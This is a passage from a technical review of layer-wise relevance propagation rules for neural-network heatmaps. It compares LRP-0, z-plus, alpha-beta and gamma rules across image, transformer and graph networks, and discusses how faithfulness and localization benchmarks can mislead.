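| Z-plus with the fallback | 0.216 |
| Weights set by each neuron's activity | 0.249 |

LRP-0 and gradient times input differ on this network, and their maps had a rank correlation of only 0.12. For a sum of −1, a GELU outputs −0.16. LRP-0 uses the ratio of output to sum, 0.16, while the gradient uses the slope, −0.08. The constant standard deviations add to the difference.

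The most important result in the table is that LRP-0 and z-plus tied on ConvNeXt-Tiny, so favoring positive contributions brought no gain in this test. On VGG-16, z-plus did far better than LRP-0, which barely beat a random map. Results from ReLU networks therefore do not necessarily hold for networks with signed activations.

In the best rule, alpha increases with a neuron's value relative to the largest in its layer, and alpha and beta add up to 1. If the neuron's value is negative, alpha is negative and beta exceeds 1, so the negative contributions get the larger share. When Gibaru and Nyiri blurred all but the 10% most relevant pixels, the network still chose the same class for 47% of the photographs, compared with 41% for repaired z-plus. Rescaling alpha to run from 0 at the layer's lowest value to 1 at its highest raised the figure to 53%.

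Both versions move relevance toward the negative contributions as a neuron's value falls. The generalized gamma rule does something similar by favoring contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output, so it might also do well on this network. That is a guess, because Gibaru and Nyiri did not test a gamma rule.

### Gamma in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each one as a list of activations called a token. Its attention layers compute weights from the tokens and use them to update each token with a weighted average of the others. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard LRP rules do not fit the softmax in this step, the multiplication of activations by one another, or layer normalization, and derives separate rules for these operations.

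Achtibat and colleagues also single out noise as a problem in vision transformers. Gradient times input suffers from shattered gradients there, as it does in deep convolutional networks, and they found that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did not clean up the maps of large transformers. The gamma rule may therefore be useful in the layers that remain ordinary weighted sums.

In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) apply the gamma rule to vision transformers that progressively merge neighboring patches, such as Swin and EfficientViT, where activations can be negative. They use the rule in all linear and convolutional layers, with $\gamma = 0.25$ except in EfficientViT's convolutions, where $\gamma = 0.05$. They found that the maps were noisy at $\gamma = 0$ and that higher values made them cleaner but biased them toward positive contributions. Because the rule conserves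 relevance at any gamma, they describe the choice as a tradeoff between visual quality and sign balance that doesn't affect the map's validity.

However, their formula is the plain gamma rule, without a separate case for negative activations. The plain rule is nearly right in a layer that follows a GELU, because a GELU's outputs are never lower than −0.17. But a layer that follows layer normalization receives activations centered near zero. If half of them are negative, half of the contributions that the rule enlarges are also negative, so the rule no longer favors positive contributions. In that case, "sign balance" is the wrong description of what gamma changes in these layers.

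The maps still do well on several measures, so the plain rule at $\gamma = 0.25$ cannot have scrambled them completely. On five networks that merge patches, the most relevant pixel fell on the object in 96% to 98% of the photographs. On three networks, the maps' rank correlation with estimated Shapley values for image segments was between 0.42 and 0.53, compared with 0.19 to 0.28 for Integrated Gradients. The generalized rule might have done better still, but Nishankar and colleagues did not try it.

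The test based on the most relevant pixel is also easy to pass. When they extended AttnLRP to the same five networks without adding rules for the new operations, the total relevance fell to zero on four of them, because some normalization layers still had the scaling problem described above. On the fifth, it tripled. The most relevant pixel still fell on the object in 80% to 98% of the photographs.

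Nishankar and colleagues also acknowledge exceptions to their claim that gamma does not affect validity. On Swin and PVT-v2, conservation held at every gamma they tried. On one version of EfficientViT, the relevance inflated sharply as gamma approached zero and recovered only at the largest setting. At the settings they chose, the pixels' total relevance ranged from 13% to 77% of the logit across the five networks. Localization depended on gamma in every network, and they suggest choosing gamma separately for each layer.

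### Splitting the network into two monotone parts

A proposal from January 2026 splits a network into two monotone parts, whose outputs never fall when an input rises. Both parts have only non-negative weights, so gamma is not needed and can be set to 0.

One can construct such a split by writing every activation as a difference of two non-negative numbers, $a_j = p_j - q_j$. The next layer then computes two sums:

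$$u_k = \sum_j \left( w_{jk}^+\, p_j + |w_{jk}^-|\, q_j \right), \qquad v_k = \sum_j \left( w_{jk}^+\, q_j + |w_{jk}^-|\, p_j \right)$$

A positive bias goes into $u_k$, and the absolute value of a negative bias goes into $v_k$. The difference $u_k - v_k$ is the neuron's original sum. For a ReLU, $p_k = \max(u_k, v_k)$ and $q_k = v_k$, so $p_k - q_k$ is the usual activation. For a leaky ReLU with slope $s$ for negative sums, $q_k$ is the same but $p_k = s\,u_k + (1-s)\max(u_k, v_k)$.

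We can write the neuron's input activations of −7 and −3 as 0 − 7 and 0 − 3. With weights of −1 and 2, $u$ is 7, all from the first input, and $v$ is 6, all from the second. Because every contribution is zero or positive, nothing cancels within either sum. LRP-0, z-plus and the gamma rule therefore all give the same shares in such a network, and the amplification is 1.

Subtracting the two maps brings the cancellation back. In the example, this gives 7 and −6, the LRP-0 relevances of the original neuron. The same happens in a whole network of ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, because LRP-0 equals gradient times input in both parts, and the difference of their gradients is the gradient of the original network. So this construction reduces noise only if one reads the two maps separately or weights them unequally.

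Read separately, each map may show little about the class, even if the difference between them does. This is because each map comes from a long product of non-negative matrices, the same kind of product that makes z-plus maps for different classes converge.

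## Whether smoother maps are more faithful to the network

LRP-0 gives grainy maps on deep image networks, and z-plus gives smooth ones. Researchers disagree about whether the grain is only noise or partly information about the decision. If it is only noise, removing it should bring the map closer to what the network does. Otherwise, the smooth map is easier to read but less accurate. Several groups have measured this, and their results depend on the test they used.

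### Four tests on VGG-16

In November 2026, Gibaru and Nyiri evaluated several rules with four tests on VGG-16, using each rule in every layer. They included the familiar rules, the rule that sets alpha and beta according to each neuron's activity, and their own Sinkhorn rule.

| Rule | Perturbation score | Relevance inside the animal | Correlation between the top two classes | Change under tiny noise |
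|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 | 1.5% |
| Z-plus | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 | 0.06% |
| Alpha2-beta1 (repaired) | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 | 0.073% |
| Weights set by activity | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 | 0.11% |
| Sinkhorn | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 | – |
| Random map | −0.001 | 0.577 | – | – |

Gibaru and Nyiri computed the perturbation score on 200 photographs from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They blurred patches of 16 by 16 pixels in order from highest to lowest total signed relevance, then in reverse. If an image had only four patches and the output started at 1, blurring the most relevant patches first might lower the output to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the reverse order might lower it to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The areas under the two curves would be 0.3 and 0.7 of the full area, and the perturbation score would be the difference, 0.4.

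The localization figures come from 200 pet photographs and use absolute relevance. The animals cover 58% of the image on average. Allowing for this, a pixel on the animal gets about 2.0 times as much relevance as a background pixel under LRP-0, 3.3 times under z-plus and 4.3 times under alpha2-beta1.

The class correlation comes from 50 photographs and also uses absolute relevance. Even LRP-0 reaches 0.76, presumably in part because both of its maps multiply the gradient by the same pixel values.

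The last column shows how much the maps changed when noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 was added to 40 photographs. The class score changed by about five millionths, but the noise switched 176 of the 13.6 million ReLUs on or off and changed the winning input in 2,785 max-pooling windows. The LRP-0 map changed about 25 times as much as the z-plus map, though few readers would notice a change of 1.5%. The difference between the maps confirms the jumps that the theory predicts for LRP-0, but it is weak evidence about faithfulness, since a map that was the same for every image would not change at all.

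The perturbation score is the strongest evidence that the grain is noise. Z-plus scores eight times as high as LRP-0, which scores barely higher than a random map.

### Why LRP-0 does badly when patches are blurred

LRP-0 equals gradient times input on this network, and the gradient describes exactly how the output responds to changes small enough to leave the state of every ReLU and pooling window unchanged. Imperceptible noise already switches 176 ReLUs, so blurring a patch must take the network far outside the region where the gradient holds. LRP-0 also multiplies each gradient by the pixel's full value, as if the pixel were set to zero, whereas blurring roughly preserves the patch's average color.

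"Faithful" has two meanings here. LRP-0 describes the network's local behavior exactly, while z-plus is much better at predicting what happens when a whole patch loses its detail. The perturbation score is the more useful guide to which object the classifier needed, because that question is about large changes.

Some of the gap may arise because positive and negative relevances cancel when the test adds them up within a patch. Suppose a patch on the animal's outline has four pixels with relevances of 5, −4, 3 and −4, and a patch of plain sky has four pixels with 0.1 each. The totals are 0 and 0.4, so the test ranks the sky patch higher. With absolute values, the totals are 16 and 0.4. LRP-0 does much better at localization, which uses absolute values, so the size of its relevances carries some information about which parts of the image the network uses. Ranking the patches by absolute relevance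 might therefore raise LRP-0's perturbation score.

Blurring the finished LRP-0 map would probably not help much. Summing over 256 pixels is already a heavy blur, which would mostly average out noise that arose separately at each pixel. Much of the problem must therefore start in higher layers, where one neuron covers many pixels.

For the same reason, the test provides little evidence about the rule in the lowest layers. A neuron in VGG-16's fourth convolutional layer depends on only 14 by 14 pixels of the input. Apart from what the biases absorb, the rules below that layer mostly redistribute relevance within a patch or into an adjacent one, so they have little effect on the patch totals. The high score for z-plus is therefore mainly evidence about the middle and upper layers, and practitioners usually avoid z-plus in the uppermost layers.

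### More smoothing does not keep helping

Z-plus and alpha2-beta1 tie on the perturbation score, differing by 0.000 ± 0.003 when compared photograph by photograph. Yet a fifth of the relevance in the alpha2-beta1 maps is negative, while the z-plus maps have no negative relevance. Alpha2-beta1 also localizes better, so these tests give no reason to prefer z-plus, the smoother rule.

Results for the other rules support the same conclusion. Setting the weights by activity gives a more diffuse map than z-plus and does slightly worse on both scores. Neither map has negative relevance. The Sinkhorn maps have none either, but they follow edges and textures. Their perturbation score is about a quarter lower, and they localize little better than a random map.

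The big gain in faithfulness comes from removing LRP-0's large canceling relevances. After that, faithfulness depends more on where a rule assigns relevance than on how smooth the map looks.

### Alpha 1 against alpha 2 in the convolutional layers

The best-known comparison of the two alpha-beta settings is from 2019, when Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested each setting in composites and in every layer. The table gives their localization scores, where a map with evenly spread relevance scores 1.

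| Setup | Pascal VOC (CaffeNet) | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with alpha1-beta0 | 2.66 | 1.70 |
| Composite with alpha2-beta1 | 2.48 | 1.80 |
| Composite with alpha1-beta0, flat rule in the first layer | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| Composite with alpha2-beta1, flat rule in the first layer | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Alpha1-beta0 in every layer | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Alpha2-beta1 in every layer | 1.84 | 1.70 |

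(The published ImageNet results give two rows the same label. The table assumes that the 1.80 belongs to the composite.)

Alpha2-beta1 beats alpha1-beta0 on both datasets when each is used in every layer. In the composites, which of the two does better on Pascal VOC depends on the rule in the first layer. Kohlbrenner and colleagues concluded that using a composite matters more than tuning alpha, and the Pascal VOC results clearly support this.

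The case is weaker on ImageNet. The score divides by the share of the image that the object's bounding box covers, which gives small objects extra weight. Without the division, the composite with alpha1-beta0 puts 69.0% of its positive relevance in the box, and alpha1-beta0 in every layer puts 69.9% there, so the composite's advantage disappears. The score also ignores negative relevance, so alpha2-beta1 isn't penalized for putting it in the wrong place.

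Judging heatmaps by localization assumes that the classifiers rely on the object. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or the background with average colors. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering the background did, especially when the object was small. Localization is therefore a reasonable guide on average, but a classifier can still rely on the background in any one photograph.

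### A benchmark where the relevant object is known

Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek tried to remove this uncertainty in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They used computer-rendered scenes of three to ten simple solids on a gray surface, with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background carries no information and the question concerns a single object, so a good map should mark that object. The benchmark has 39,761 of these simple questions about 10,000 images, and 100,000 harder questions that can involve several objects.

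Their network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored only the maps for correct answers. Mass accuracy is the share of the relevance that falls on the right object. Rank accuracy is the share of the k most relevant pixels that lie on the object, where k is the number of pixels in the object. The object covers 2.6% of the image on average, so a random map would score close to zero on both.

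| Method | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha1-beta0 in the hidden layers, pixel-range rule in the first | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Alpha1-beta0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |

This is the best result for a positive-only rule on any test with known answers discussed here. Arras and colleagues tested the alpha-beta rule only at alpha1-beta0, so the benchmark does not show whether keeping negative contributions would help. They report that the epsilon rule did very poorly when they used it in every layer. A composite with epsilon in the last three layers did as well as alpha1-beta0 or slightly worse. Extending epsilon to all the fully connected layers made the maps consistently worse, although the usual advice for image classifiers is to use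 epsilon in those layers.

The mass figures are higher than the raw maps would give. Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark itself, including how to combine the three color channels, and for LRP, adding up the squared relevances worked best. If ten object pixels have a relevance of 3 each and 90 background pixels have 0.3 each, the object has 53% of the relevance before squaring and 92% after. Most of the other methods had the same advantage, and rank accuracy does not involve squaring, so the order of the methods is more trustworthy than the 0.85 figure.

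The benchmark also shows how localization scores can mislead. When asked for the color of a yellow ball, the network answered "brown", and the maps from several methods highlighted a small brown cylinder nearby. Every method got a mass accuracy of zero for this question, but the maps were probably right, because the network seems to have based its answer on the wrong object. For this reason, Arras and colleagues excluded wrong answers from their scores.

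However, a map can score high on the benchmark without depending on the answer. The network processes the question separately and combines it with the image after four convolutional layers. After that, the question affects the activations at each position in the image. Z-plus divides relevance according to those activations, so it can highlight the object the question refers to, whichever answer it is explaining. This would account for Sixt and Landgraf's finding, on a similar task, that the maps changed with the question but not with the answer.

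Arras and colleagues could not confirm, in their 12-layer network, that the convergence described by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf harms the maps, and they suggested that it may matter mainly in very deep networks. But they made maps only for the answer that the network gave, so their scores would not have revealed a failure to distinguish between answers.

### Small graphs with a planted signal

In *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (May 2026), Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues included the gamma rule in a comparison on graph networks, which update each node of a graph using the values of its neighbors. They made graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, raised or lowered the values of certain nodes, and trained a small network to tell the two cases apart. A good map should put its relevance on the altered nodes. The table gives the share of absolute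 relevance on those nodes.

| Altered nodes | Epsilon | Gamma | Alpha-beta | Z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single node | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| A hub and its neighbors | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| A connected group of five | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| A chain of five | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

On the last three patterns, gamma and epsilon do far better than z-plus, the reverse of the result on CLEVR-XAI. Spreading the relevance evenly would give 0.42 on the two patterns with five altered nodes out of 12, so z-plus is not far above chance there.

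The likely reason is the sign of the inputs. Higgins and colleagues implemented z-plus by keeping only positive inputs and positive weights. If an altered node has a value of −2 and a weight of −1, its contribution is +2, which a rule based on positive contributions would count but their version leaves out. The altered nodes were mostly negative in about half the graphs, and z-plus ranked one of them first in 60% to 64% of the graphs with these three patterns. This is roughly the result one would expect if z-plus worked on the positive graphs and mostly failed on the others. The result is a good reason to be cautious about using this version on signed data, but it is weak evidence against z-plus in a ReLU image network.

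The results in the single-node row reflect the network more than the rules, because that network was correct only 80% of the time. In a separate experiment on the same pattern, where the network made no errors, the epsilon rule put 0.65 of its relevance on the correct node, compared with 0.16 in that row.

Gamma beats epsilon in every row, but never by more than 0.06. Higgins and colleagues do not give the value of gamma or alpha. A network with three graph layers and a dozen inputs probably has little of the noise that gamma is meant to reduce, so this comparison can show at most that gamma is no worse than epsilon there.

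### How a map can score well and ignore the class

Gibaru and Nyiri warn that their perturbation test gives better scores to maps that cover the object. Suppose the network's second choice for a photograph of a husky is "malamute". Blurring the dog lowers both class scores, and blurring the background does little to either, so a single map that marks the dog will do well for both classes. Someone could draw the dog's outline by hand, without running the network, and get a perfect localization score and probably a good perturbation score.

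The 0.431 and the 1.00 for z-plus are consistent, because its maps highlight the region the network relies on and rank the pixels in that region the same way for both classes. The rank-1 theorem explains how this can happen.

Arras and colleagues think people may expect too much of classifiers trained on one object per image. They argue that such a network detects every important feature in the image and only the last layer turns these features into class scores, so similar maps for different classes are unsurprising. But the last layer weights the features of an elephant and a zebra differently, and when both animals are in the picture, an explanation of "zebra" should reflect those weights.

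Blurring also has problems. Arras and colleagues point out that a partly altered image may look unlike anything in the training data, which may make the network's response unreliable. They also want each method compared with both a random order of patches and the best possible order, found by brute-force search. Gibaru and Nyiri give only the random baseline, so we can't tell how far above 0.431 a method could score.

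A small change to the perturbation test would expose maps that ignore the class. Take photographs that contain two objects, say a cat and a dog, and make a map for each. Let $A_{\text{cat}}(M)$ be the perturbation score for the cat output when map $M$ sets the order of the patches, and likewise for the dog. Then compute

$$T = \left[A_{\text{cat}}(M_{\text{cat}}) - A_{\text{dog}}(M_{\text{cat}})\right] + \left[A_{\text{dog}}(M_{\text{dog}}) - A_{\text{cat}}(M_{\text{dog}})\right]$$

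If the two maps rank the patches in the same order, the brackets cancel and $T$ is zero, however well the maps cover the animals. For example, if both maps score 0.45 for the cat output and 0.40 for the dog output, the usual perturbation score averages 0.425, but $T$ is 0. If each map instead scores 0.5 for its own animal and 0.1 for the other, the usual score rises only to 0.5, while $T$ rises to 0.8.

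A random map also gets a $T$ of about zero, so noise would not raise a method's score as it can in the random-logit test. LRP-0 would score well only if the differences between its maps for different classes predicted something, and z-plus only if its maps differed between classes at all. The test would still miss differences smaller than a patch, such as which features of the cat's ear mattered.

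### What is known about gamma by itself

None of these comparisons isolates the most common use of the gamma rule, a small gamma in the lower convolutional layers with other rules above. A direct experiment would keep the rules in the upper layers fixed, raise gamma step by step in the lower ones, and measure smoothness and faithfulness at each step.

There is only partial evidence on whether smoother maps are more faithful to the network. Pahde and colleagues found that using the gamma rule in the lowest layers of VGG-13 mainly affected how stable the maps were. Bley and colleagues found that using it in every layer made explanations slightly more faithful on tabular data.

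These results fit the view that a moderate gamma removes noise without making the map much less faithful, but they come from different networks, layers and tests. To test the lowest layers of an image network, the experiment would also need patches much smaller than 16 by 16 pixels. With large patches, the perturbation score could stay flat as gamma rises even if the map's fine detail got better or worse.
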